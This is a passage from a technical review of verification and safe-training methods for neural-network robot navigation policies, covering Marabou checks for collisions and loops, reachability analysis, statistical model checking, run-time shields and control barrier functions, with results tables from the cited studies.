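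These loops can be sensitive to small changes in the scene. In one example, a simulated robot alternates between right and left turns and never reaches its target. When an obstacle stands 30 degrees to its left in an otherwise almost identical scene, the robot leaves the loop and reaches the target.

### Results for 780 policies

Amir and colleagues trained their policies with three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the future reward of each action. Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. PPO does this too, but limits how much the policy can change in each update and uses a second network to evaluate the results. The researchers ran each algorithm from 52 random starting points and kept five versions of the policy from each run, for a total of 260 policies per algorithm. These are the 780 small networks from the first section, and all of them had a success rate of at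 least 96% during training.

They then checked each policy for the three single-step collisions and the three loops, using Marabou. The table gives the number of policies that violated each property. Where Marabou did not decide all 260 queries, the table also gives the number it decided:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Left collision | 259 | 255 | 196 |
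| Right collision | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one collision property | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 of 259 |
| Left cycle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Right cycle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |
| **Policies that passed all six checks** | **0** | **0** | **2** |

Of the 28 policies that passed the collision checks, 24 came from PPO and four from Reinforce. The loop checks eliminated 26 of the 28, so an engineer who tested only for collisions would have accepted many policies that can get stuck.

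No algorithm was best on every property. PPO produced the fewest collision violations, but its policies were more likely than Reinforce's to have an alternating loop (82% compared with 56%). Reinforce had a strong bias to the right, with 120 of its 125 full cycles in that direction. Amir and colleagues do not explain this bias.

The figures for full cycles are less certain than the others. Marabou usually settled a collision query within seconds and an alternating loop within minutes, but a twelve-step query usually took hours. About 450 of the 1,560 twelve-step queries reached the limit of 12 hours. Amir and colleagues leave these out when they calculate that 44.8% of the DDQN queries, 30.7% of the Reinforce queries and 12.4% of the PPO queries revealed a cycle. If all the undecided queries are included, the true shares could be anywhere in these ranges:

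| Algorithm | Undecided queries (of 520) | Lowest possible share with a cycle | Highest possible share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 270 | 22% | 73% |
| Reinforce | 113 | 24% | 46% |
| PPO | 68 | 11% | 24% |

PPO's share is therefore lower than Reinforce's in any case, though possibly only slightly. It is probably lower than DDQN's too, but this can't be proven from the data.

Longer training sometimes removed a good property. Amir and colleagues compared the five versions from each training run and counted how often a later version had a full cycle in a given direction that an earlier version lacked. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. They had expected PPO to be the most stable, because it limits how much each update can change the policy.

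Like the collision queries, the loop queries required each chosen turn to win by a margin. Amir and colleagues divided the collision margin by the number of decisions in the query, so for PPO it was about 2.4 for an alternating loop and 0.4 for a full cycle. The two policies that passed may still have loops in which a turn wins by less. But a loop with a clear margin is more likely to persist, because small sensor errors are less likely to change one of its decisions and free the robot.

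PPO and Reinforce policies normally choose their actions at random, so they would eventually leave most loops. The loop results for these two algorithms therefore hold only for the deterministic versions that Marabou checked.

### The over-cautious survivor

The two policies that passed all six checks are the pair from the earlier bravery test, with distances of about 0.42 and 0.88 metres. If the target is 40 centimetres ahead and a wall is 30 centimetres behind it, the cautious robot cannot drive straight to the target. It has to approach from the side, which may not be possible in a narrow room.

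Excessive caution is thus another liveness failure, and neither the collision checks nor the loop checks detect it. Amir and colleagues recommend filtering out unsafe policies first and then choosing the least cautious of the rest. Their filtering left only two of 780 policies to choose between.

### Would a cheaper search have been enough?

A gradient attack is a cheap form of falsification. It starts from one input, calculates which small change would most increase the score of the forbidden action, makes that change and repeats. Amir and colleagues ran a standard attack of this kind on the three collision properties, with the same margins as in the verification:

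| Algorithm | Violations found by Marabou | Violations found by the attack | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 58% |
| Total | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% |

The attack missed a third of the violations, and it missed more for PPO than for Reinforce. An engineer who used the attack to compare the algorithms would have overestimated how much safer PPO is than Reinforce.

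However, this was a weak version of the attack. Each search started from the centre of the box and made 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change each input by at most 0.4. The target's angle runs from 0 to 1, so the search could never reach angles below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several searches from random starting points would probably have found more violations.

The trials on the physical robot confirmed loops as well as collisions. Amir and colleagues published a video of some trials but did not report how many they ran or how often the verifier's prediction was correct. Some counterexamples therefore do occur on the physical robot, but the share that do can't be determined from these trials.

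### Proofs for runs of any length

Linking several copies of a network is a general technique called bounded model checking. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) expresses it as a formula in which a transition rule T connects each input to the next. It starts with one decision and increases the number of decisions, k, step by step. A violation may still occur at decision k + 1 even if the verifier finds none in the first k decisions.

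A method called k-induction can remove this limit. The verifier first proves that the property holds for the first k decisions. It then proves that whenever the property has held for k decisions in a row, starting from any state, it also holds for the next one. Together, these results cover runs of any length. The braking argument at the start of this section is an induction with k = 1, because having enough room to stop before one step guarantees enough room after it.

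*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) uses k-induction to prove liveness for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The proof needs a ranking function, which is a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. If every stretch of the flight reduces it, the spacecraft must eventually arrive. Distance to the other spacecraft is the natural choice, but it can rise when the spacecraft temporarily moves away. Checking several steps together can allow for such a detour.

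This problem is harder for a robot in a building. It may have to drive several metres away from its target to get round a long wall, and the verifier would have to link enough steps to cover the whole detour. The number of steps can't be worked out without knowing the length of the wall.

### Closed-loop reachability

If an engineer knows the surroundings and how the robot moves, a program can follow a whole set of positions through a run. This is closed-loop reachability analysis. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define the set of positions that the robot can reach after each step as follows:

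R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ; π)

Here X₀ is the set of starting positions, π is the policy and f combines the policy with the motion model. The run is safe if none of these sets overlaps an obstacle, and the robot arrives if the last set lies entirely inside the goal region. Computing the sets exactly takes too long for most networks, so the program computes larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. If the larger sets avoid every obstacle, the true ones do too.

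A small example shows how quickly the larger sets can grow. A robot drives straight at a wall, and x is its distance from the wall in metres. The policy chooses the length of the next step:

u = max(0, 0.5x − 0.1)

The robot's new distance from the wall is x − u. It can start anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0 metres away. It slows down as it gets closer and stops 0.2 metres from the wall.

**Step 1.** Over this range, the policy chooses steps between 0.2 and 0.4 metres. A program that treats position and step length as independent subtracts the longest step from the shortest distance (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2) and the shortest step from the longest distance (1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8). It therefore computes a range of 0.2 to 0.8 metres, although the robot can only be between 0.4 and 0.6 metres away.

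In step 2, the policy chooses moves of 0 to 0.3 metres for distances of 0.2 to 0.8 metres from the wall. The same calculation gives a new distance between −0.1 and 0.8 metres. A negative distance means the robot has hit the wall, so the program cannot prove the run is safe, even though the true range is 0.3 to 0.4 metres.

The true set halves in width with each decision, while the computed set becomes 1.5 times as wide. The computed set is too wide because the program combines a distance of 0.6 metres with a step of 0.4 metres, which the policy chooses only at a distance of 1.0 metre. Everett and colleagues avoid this error by keeping a linear relation between the robot's state and the policy's output, as in the linear relaxation described earlier. In this example the relation is exact, because the new distance is always 0.5x + 0.1, where x is the current distance in metres.

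Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps:

| Method | Distance after step 1 (m) | Distance after step 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Independent intervals | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.8 |
| Independent intervals, starting range cut in half | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

With the starting range cut in half, even the crude calculation proves that the robot does not hit the wall in two steps.

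Another source of error is the shape of the sets. If the program encloses each set in an upright box, every turn makes the box bigger, an effect known as wrapping. Suppose an obstacle's position relative to the robot is known to within a square with sides of 10 centimetres. When the robot turns 30 degrees on the spot, the square appears rotated, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of 13.7 centimetres. After twelve such turns, the robot faces its original direction again, but the sides of the box have grown to about 4.2 metres.

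The program can reduce these errors by analysing all the steps in one calculation instead of enclosing the set after each step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes this choice as a trade-off between computing time and tight bounds. Compared with the best earlier method, Everett and colleagues report sets with a fifth of the excess size in 1/150 of the time. But *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists the build-up of error over many steps as an open question. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues still describe scalability as the main obstacle to multi-step verification. They also note that it has no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell which tools are best.

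### Reachability with a laser scanner

In the example above, the policy receives its distance from the wall directly. A policy with a laser scanner needs an additional model that calculates every reading from the robot's position and a map.

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) built such a model for a small racing car that drives through hallways with 90-degree turns. The policy steers using laser readings alone, without a map, but the verifier needs the position of every wall. The car starts anywhere within a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds at up to 2.4 metres per second. It makes ten decisions a second, or 70 in total. The property is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

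The verifier, Verisig, could handle about 40 laser beams, whereas the car's real scanner has 1,081. Only about 10% of the computing time went into the neural network, and most of the rest went into the car's motion and the laser readings. If the car's position is uncertain, a beam near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. Beams almost parallel to a wall are also a problem, because a small change in the car's heading changes their readings a lot. From 0.75 metres away, a beam at 12 degrees to the wall reads 3.6 metres, and at 10 degrees it reads 4.3 metres, so a 2-degree uncertainty in heading makes the reading uncertain by about 70 centimetres.

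Ivanov and colleagues then ran the verified policies on the real car. It completed about 90% of its runs safely when they covered all reflective surfaces. It crashed more often when they left them uncovered, because the laser beams bounced off and returned false distances. The proofs were correct for the modelled hallway, but the model assumed that every beam measures the distance to the wall it hits.

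The method in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) also needs a map. It divides the robot's surroundings into regions, and in each region a linear formula gives the laser readings at every position. Either method could work for a mapless robot only in buildings that an engineer has already measured, and moving a cupboard would require a new proof.

### Properties in temporal logic

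Temporal logic can express requirements on a whole run in one formula. Its two most useful operators are □, which means "always", and ◇, which means "eventually". Manganaris and colleagues describe a version called signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities and can add time limits. A navigation task could have this formula:

□(d ≥ 0.14) ∧ ◇[0, 60](g ≤ 0.2)

Here d is the distance from the centre of the robot to the nearest obstacle and g is the distance to the target, both in metres. The formula requires the robot to stay at least 14 centimetres from every obstacle throughout the run and to come within 20 centimetres of the target in the first 60 seconds. The "always" part is a safety property. The "eventually" part would be a liveness property without the time limit, but with the limit a one-minute recording can refute it.

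Signal temporal logic also measures how clearly a run satisfies the formula, which its users call robustness. Suppose a program records these distances:

| Time (s) | Distance to nearest obstacle, d (m) | Distance to target, g (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The "always" part depends on the worst moment, when the robot has 0.17 − 0.14 = 0.03 metres to spare. The "eventually" part depends on the best moment, when the robot is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 metres inside the limit. Both parts have to hold, so the robustness is the smaller value, 0.03. A negative value would mean that the run violates the formula.

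Checking one recorded run against the formula is easy, but proving that every possible run satisfies it is much harder. The classical method translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and tracks which requirements are still open, and then combines the automaton with a model of the robot and its surroundings. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original. Manganaris and colleagues describe an alternative by Hashemi and colleagues (2023), who build a neural network that calculates the robustness of a run from its starting state. An ordinary verifier can then check whether any starting state gives negative robustness.

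Both methods need a model in which d has a value at every moment. A mapless robot measures g but not d, because the nearest obstacle may stand between two of its laser beams. If an engineer replaces d with the shortest laser reading, the robot can evaluate the formula itself, but a run may then satisfy the formula even though the robot hits a chair leg that the beams missed.

### Statistical verification

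An engineer can also test a policy in many simulated runs and use the results to estimate an upper limit on how often it violates a property. This method, statistical model checking, treats the simulator as a black box, so it works for networks and motion models of any size. If the chance of a violation per run is greater than ε, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1%, this falls below 1% at N = 459. After 459 runs without a violation, the engineer can say with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate the property. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 4,603 such runs.

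Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build this test into the training. Their method, Curr-ES, works as follows:

1. Choose a small region of starting states from which a simple controller is provably safe under a simplified model of the robot.
2. Train a neural network to control the robot from a set of states in this region.
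3. Test it on randomly drawn starting states and disturbances. If a run violates a constraint or earns too little reward, add it to the training set, train again and restart the test.
4. If the policy passes, enlarge the region and repeat. Stop when no further enlargement succeeds.

The August 2026 study applies this method to a cart that balances a pole and to a drone with four rotors. The constraints limit quantities such as position, speed and tilt. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. The cart's state has four dimensions and the drone's has twelve, so if these figures are ratios of volume, both regions became about 1.57 times as wide per dimension.

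Curcio and colleagues compared Curr-ES with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and three variants of SAC that are meant to make it safer or more stable. The table gives the estimated share of runs that violated a constraint:

| Method | Cart, starting region | Cart, enlarged region | Drone, starting region | Drone, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
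| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC-Lyapunov | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC-Residual | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The zeros mean that no violations occurred in the test, which guarantees a violation rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. A robot with a rate of exactly 1% would have a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 runs. The enlarged regions also favour Curr-ES, because the method grew them for as long as its own policy passed. The starting regions give a fairer comparison, and Curr-ES is clearly better there too.

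Curcio and colleagues tested Curr-ES on the physical cart and drone against the simple controller from the first step. A version of Curr-ES trained with sensor and motor noise followed its path most accurately on the drone, including in wind from a large fan. The simple controller failed in the wind, although it came with a mathematical proof for its simplified model.

Policies from the first round of Curr-ES also passed the statistical test, but only for the small starting region. In a more realistic simulator, neither of the two first-round drone policies completed its flight. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for using a policy on a real robot. The failures also show that a guarantee from one simulator may not hold in another, because the physics differs or the flight leaves the tested region.

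These experiments involve no obstacles or unknown buildings, and a motion-capture system provides the drone's position. To apply the method to a mapless robot, an engineer would have to write a program that generates random buildings, with furniture, people and sensor faults. The guarantee would then cover runs of a fixed length in buildings generated by that program. If the program never places a glass door in a corridor, 4,603 successful runs provide no evidence about what the robot does in front of one.

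## How are the properties used to train a policy or correct its actions?

When a verifier finds that a policy breaks a rule, the engineer can use the rule in further training so that the policy breaks it less often, or add a program that replaces forbidden actions while the robot is driving.

### A penalty for breaking rules nearby

The usual way to teach a robot to avoid collisions is to assign a cost of 1 when it hits something and 0 otherwise. Marchesini and colleagues object that this cost gives no information about similar situations. If the robot drives into a box with a front sensor reading of 0.03 and the target to its left, the cost applies only to that input. The robot has to hit more boxes to learn that driving forward is also wrong when the reading is 0.04 or the target is to its right.

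They replace the collision cost with a penalty based on the rules. At every training step, a program does the following:

1. Find all the rules whose precondition contains the robot's current input.
2. Draw the same number of random inputs from each of these preconditions.
3. Run the policy on these inputs and count how often it chooses the action that the rule forbids.
4. Divide the count by the total number of inputs drawn, and subtract the result from the reward.

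Suppose obstacles are close in front of the robot and on its right, so the rules against driving forward and turning right both apply. The program draws 100 inputs for each rule. The policy drives forward on 60 of the first 100 and turns right on 20 of the second 100, so the penalty is 80/200, or 0.4. The robot receives this penalty without hitting anything.

A verifier could compute the violation rate exactly, but it is much too slow to run at every training step. Marchesini and colleagues compared the verifier ProVe with estimation from random inputs on ten policies from different stages of training. ProVe took 2 minutes 37 seconds on average and gave a mean violation rate of 76.53%. With 100 random inputs, the estimate was 76.00% and took about 0.05 seconds. Calling ProVe at each of 10,000 training steps would take about 18 days.

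However, violation rates of around 75% are easier to estimate than very low ones. If a policy breaks a rule on only 0.1% of the inputs that meet the precondition, a random sample of 100 inputs will contain no violations about 90% of the time. The penalty therefore almost disappears once the policy is nearly safe.

### Results of the violation penalty

Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated TurtleBot3 in 4-by-4-metre rooms with either fixed boxes or moving cylinders. A collision ends the run in some versions, while in others the robot can pass through obstacles, which makes safe behaviour harder to learn because driving through them can earn more reward.

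They compared four versions of PPO in the rooms with passable obstacles. One had no safety term, one subtracted a cost for each collision, and one subtracted the violation penalty. The fourth, LPPO, has a limit on the average collision cost. It gives the cost more weight while the average is above the limit and less when it is below. Each version had ten training runs. They then tested the best policies in a new room of 6 by 6 metres and used ProVe to measure the violation rates for the rules against driving forward, turning left and turning right:

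| Training method | Targets reached, new room | Collision cost, new room | Cost per target | Summed violation rates, fixed obstacles | Summed violation rates, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Collision cost | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| LPPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 1.17 | 0.37 |

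In the new room, the violation penalty was better than the collision cost on both measures. LPPO had about the same collision cost but reached only a third as many targets.

The evidence from the verifier is weaker. The paper gives no unit for the violation rates, so a total of 1.11 across the three rules could mean 1.11% or an average of 37% per rule. It also gives LPPO's total for fixed obstacles as 1.21, but the three rates add up to 1.17. With fixed obstacles, the violation penalty lowered the total by only about 10% compared with no safety term, and individual rates varied by more than that between runs.

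This effect may be small because the penalty depends on what the policy would do across the whole precondition, not on the action it has just taken. In the example above, the robot loses 0.4 even if it correctly turns left. PPO treats the penalty as an ordinary part of the reward, so the policy mainly learns to avoid situations in which the rules apply. This keeps the robot away from obstacles, but the penalty gives little direct guidance on how to act near one.

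The penalty still helps when an engineer cannot write detailed preconditions. Marchesini and colleagues also tried boxes with the same small width for every input, instead of letting the target be anywhere. These boxes gave worse results than the wide preconditions but better results than the collision cost.

### Retraining where the policy failed

Training runs normally start from random positions, so a robot may wait a long time before it meets a particular dangerous situation again. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, start some runs close to earlier failures instead. Their method works as follows:

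1. After a collision, build a box around the inputs from just before it and merge it with similar stored boxes, as in CROP, the method that collects rules from collisions.
2. At the start of each run, choose with probability ε to place the robot in a situation from a stored box. Otherwise, choose a random starting position.
3. Lower ε steadily from 1 to a minimum, so that later runs start mostly from ordinary positions.

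These boxes serve as starting points, whereas CROP's serve as rules. The method needs a simulator that can restart in a chosen situation, and it assumes that situations close to a failure are also dangerous. Where this is doubtful, as in power networks, Marzari and colleagues store the exact inputs instead of a box.

ε-retrain was added to PPO, to TRPO (a related algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy), and to versions of both with a cost limit. Each method had 50 training runs per task. In navigation, PPO with a cost limit exceeded that limit in 46% of training steps without ε-retrain and 44% with it. The figures for TRPO were 64% and 56%. The reduction was much larger for a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, where PPO's share fell from 57% to 4%. In the power network, however, the share rose from 44% to 59% with PPO and from 58% to 79% with TRPO, probably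 because the policy kept restarting when the network was already unstable.

Marzari and colleagues then verified the navigation policies in three of the stored boxes. The rule was to stay below the speeds that would cause a collision. Each cell gives the average violation rate with ε-retrain, followed by the rate without it:

| Algorithm | Box 1 (%) | Box 2 (%) | Box 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.007 / 0.012 | 0.011 / 0.017 | 0.22 / 0.59 |
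| TRPO | 0.014 / 0.015 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 1 / 0.8 |
| PPO with cost limit | 0.006 / 0.013 | 0 / 0.05 | 0.012 / 0.1 |
| TRPO with cost limit | 0.0004 / 0.00005 | 0.007 / 0.012 | 0.46 / 0.58 |

The rate was lower with ε-retrain in ten of the twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. All three boxes come from the training of ε-retrain policies, which gives those policies an advantage. Testing on boxes from the other policies' collisions would have been fairer.

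Two TRPO policies, one ordinary and one retrained, were also transferred to a physical TurtleBot3 and tested in several difficult situations, some with part of the laser scan blocked. The ordinary policy tended to drive straight ahead and collide, while the retrained one took a longer, safer path. This illustrates the intended effect of the retraining, but the test compares only two policies.

### Why the finished policy still needs a verifier

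Neither method can guarantee that the trained policy obeys a rule. Marzari and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy's reward, but the bound does not cover rule violations. They add that the theory behind it does not hold for most practical algorithms. Marchesini and colleagues write that it is unclear how methods like theirs could provide guarantees, so they verified their policies after training. Manganaris and colleagues warn more generally that policies can collect reward in ways the reward function's designer did not intend.

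The 2024 shielding work by Corsi and colleagues shows how likely a policy is to fail the final check. They trained more than 250 policies for each of two tasks, Particle World and mapless navigation, and selected the five best for each. None of the selected policies collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found violations in all five Particle World policies. They report that none of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on every input.

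An engineer could train such a policy further and verify it again, but this may never succeed. Alternatively, the engineer could accept the policy's faults and correct its actions at run time.

### Looking up unsafe inputs for the Panda arm

Corsi and colleagues (2021) propose a simple run-time check for the Panda arm. ProVe returns a list of boxes of inputs for which the policy breaks a joint-limit rule. Before each movement, a program searches this list for a box that contains the current input. If it finds one, the policy is about to break the rule, and the program can block the action.

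The arm takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2 degrees. At the trained policies' low violation rates, searching the whole list always took less time than that, so the check would not delay the arm. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search took about 1.02 seconds. Turning a joint by 90 degrees takes 45 steps, so with a search at every step, the turn would take about 46 seconds instead of half a second.

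The search time depends on the number of boxes, not directly on the violation rate. One large box could cover 12% of the precondition and take almost no time to check. The program could also search faster by sorting the boxes, for example by joint angle, instead of going through all of them.

A joint-limit rule, however, doesn't need a stored list, which saves time only when it replaces a slow calculation. The policy has already scored the twelve actions for the current input. If a joint is at its limit and the highest-scoring action would turn it further out, a program can instead choose the highest-scoring action that the rules allow. Checking a property is hard only when the check has to cover infinitely many inputs at once, and this one covers only the current input.

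### Calling a shield only in unsafe regions

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and, if the action would break a rule, calculates a permitted one to replace it. This can be slow. Corsi and colleagues generate their shields automatically from temporal logic formulas.

In Particle World, the five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and no collisions with one. The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of actions, but it checked all of them, so an episode took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as with the policy alone.

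Verification-guided shielding avoids many of these checks by finding out in advance where the policy is safe:

1. ε-ProVe, the approximate enumeration method, divides the inputs into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that are unsafe.
2. Marabou tries to prove that the policy obeys the rules in each probably safe box. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, because searching all of them would take too long. Particle World had about 60,000 per policy. The merged boxes include some safe inputs, which costs time but does not make the robot less safe.
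4. A solver can then rewrite the list of boxes as a shorter logical formula.
5. At run time, a program checks whether the current input is in an unsafe box and calls the shield only if it is.

For each Particle World policy, Marabou's proofs took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a computing cluster, and all the other steps together took less than 15 minutes. Corsi and colleagues left the fourth step out of the run-time tests because the formula was slightly slower to check than the boxes. They ran these tests on a laptop, whose computing power is closer to that of a mobile robot:

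| Task | Policy | Time in unsafe boxes | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 12 | 28.6% | 40.0× | 14.1× |
| | 66 | 32.4% | 32.5× | 13.1× |
| | 239 | 44.5% | 36.3× | 21.5× |
| | 251 | 37.6% | 31.1× | 13.2× |
| | 258 | 33.8% | 35.5× | 13.9× |
| Mapless navigation | 104 | 61.7% | 4.8× | 3.6× |
| | 225 | 53.1% | 4.4× | 3.5× |
| | 239 | 2.1% | 4.5× | 1.8× |
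| | 243 | 1.3% | 4.5× | 1.6× |
| | 310 | 3.4% | 4.6× | 1.5× |

The guided shield saved between 20% and 71% of the computing time, depending on how often the robot entered the unsafe boxes. Two of the navigation policies benefited least because they spent more than half their time in those boxes.

These ratios may overstate the problem, because the policies are so small that even 40 times their computing time can be short. If a policy needs 20 microseconds per decision, 40 times that is 0.8 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. Corsi and colleagues also gave each shield 1,000 formulas, a number which they note affects the total overhead but not the relative saving. The five speed rules for mapless navigation are simple inequalities, which a program could check directly at every step. The method is more useful for shields that have to plan several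 steps ahead or solve a difficult problem to find a safe action.

After any further training, the engineer has to repeat the first four steps, because the unsafe regions can move.

### Rule compliance is not absolute safety

In Particle World, a rule that limits each step to the measured distance prevents every collision if it is followed. In mapless navigation, a robot can obey the speed rules and still collide, partly because an obstacle can stand between two laser beams. Corsi and colleagues therefore aim only to satisfy the stated rules in this task.

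To save time in the published experiment, Corsi and colleagues skipped Marabou's proofs for mapless navigation and relied on ε-ProVe's estimates, so a box on the safe list may contain a few inputs on which the policy breaks a rule. If the robot receives one of them, the program does not call the shield and the robot carries out the forbidden action. An engineer could avoid this by running the proofs or leaving the shield on.

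A shield also cannot help when the rules permit no action. This happens with the speed rules at very short distance readings if the robot cannot reverse. When the rules permit several actions, the shield may not choose the best one for reaching the target.

### Control barrier functions

A shield that only checks the next step can let a robot drive so fast that it can no longer stop. A control barrier function prevents this by limiting how quickly the robot may approach the edge of a safe set. The function, h, is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every moment, the robot's motion has to satisfy

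dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces α · h with any increasing function that is zero when h is zero.) The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly h may fall. At the edge itself, h may not fall at all, so a robot that starts inside the set stays there.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and has to stay at least 0.2 metres away. If d is its distance from the wall, h is d − 0.2. Driving at speed v makes h fall at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α · (d − 0.2). With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.7 metres away and up to 0.2 metres per second at 0.4 metres, and it has to stand still at 0.2 metres.

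The constant α has to suit the robot's brakes, because a robot that follows this limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of α times its speed. The robot in the previous section's braking example drives at 0.5 metres per second and can slow by 0.5 metres per second each second, so with α = 1 it can only just follow the limit. With α = 5, the limit would allow full speed until the robot is 0.3 metres from the wall and then require it to brake five times as hard as it can. The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has a permitted movement that the robot can carry out.

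To combine a barrier function with a trained policy, software looks for the smallest change to the policy's speeds that satisfies the condition. Finding this change is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If the policy outputs 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 0.4 metres, the software reduces the speed to 0.2 metres per second. At the same distance, it leaves a speed of 0.1 metres per second unchanged.

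A robot without a map also has to locate obstacles. *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation* (Long, Qian and colleagues, 2020) trains small neural networks on the robot's range measurements while it drives, to estimate its distance from each object. The paper's safety condition allows for errors in these estimates.

### A barrier from enumerated unsafe regions

Most barrier functions describe only the obstacles, so they are the same for every policy. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) also use information about where a particular policy fails. During training, they record the inputs on which the policy took an unsafe action. Afterwards, they define a box around each input and use probabilistic enumeration to find the unsafe regions inside it. The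 parts of the boxes outside those regions form the safe set.

Their barrier function is

h = (distance from the detected obstacle)² − (required distance)²

The engineer sets a fixed minimum for the required distance according to the sensor's precision, and the required distance can be larger depending on where the unsafe regions are. If the policy's forward and turning speeds would violate the barrier condition, a quadratic program corrects them.

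Marzari and colleagues tested this on a simulated TurtleBot3 among fixed obstacles and on a simulated boat with drift, sensor noise and other disturbances. They used ordinary PPO, PPO with a penalty of 0.01 for collisions, and PPO with a cost limit of zero. All three still collided at the end of training. With the barrier, none collided in 100 test runs, and all reached their targets more often.

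They then selected the three best policies with the cost limit and tested them on a physical TurtleBot3:

| | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 72.7% | 24.9% |
| Policy with barrier | 100% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the tests are too small to show that collisions are very rare. A robot that collides in 3% of its runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision. Marzari and colleagues report averages over ten runs for the physical robot, but their table includes a success rate of 72.7%, which is impossible with ten runs or with ten for each of three policies. The number of runs behind the table is therefore unclear.

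The paper's mathematical argument for safety also has gaps. Marzari and colleagues combine the safe parts of all the boxes into one set, but an input that is unsafe in one box may count as safe in another. For example, when obstacles are close in front and on the right and the policy drives forward, the input is unsafe in a box for the rule against driving forward. It is safe in an overlapping box for the rule against turning right, so the combined safe set includes it.

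The formula for the required distance from an obstacle is also puzzling, because that distance grows with the square of the robot's distance from the centre of an unsafe region. At 2 metres from the centre, the robot would have to stay 4 metres from the obstacle, but at half a metre, only 25 centimetres. The program the researchers ran may work differently. In the TurtleBot3 version, turning on the spot also counts as moving towards or away from an obstacle, which would be correct for a point one metre in front of the robot but not for the robot's centre.

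The absence of collisions is therefore an experimental result and does not follow from the published proof. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues class the method as probabilistic but say it covers many steps. They add that policies combined with barrier functions or shields still require verification, but of the added components. If a neural network represents the barrier, for instance, that network also needs to be verified.

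### What each method assumes and guarantees

| Method | What it requires | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Violation penalty | Written or generated rules, and training in a simulator | Nothing, but violations usually become rarer |
| ε-retrain | A collision signal, and a simulator that can restart in a chosen situation | Nothing, but violations often become rarer |
| Run-time lookup | A complete list of unsafe boxes, and time to search it | No forbidden action within the rules' preconditions, if a permitted one exists |
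| Guided shield | Proofs for the boxes in which the shield is off, and a permitted action for every input | Compliance with the stated rules |
| Barrier function | Correct obstacle positions, an accurate motion model, and a movement that satisfies the condition in every safe state | The robot stays in the safe set |

An engineer can combine training and run-time methods. A policy that rarely breaks the rules has fewer unsafe regions, so a guided shield can stay off for longer. The policy also needs fewer corrections, and each correction may take the robot away from its target.

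Corrections can also leave a robot stuck. Suppose the target is behind a wall and the policy keeps driving the robot towards it. A shield that reduces the speed to zero prevents the collision, but the robot's sensor readings then stay the same, so a deterministic policy will keep choosing the same action and the shield will keep blocking it.

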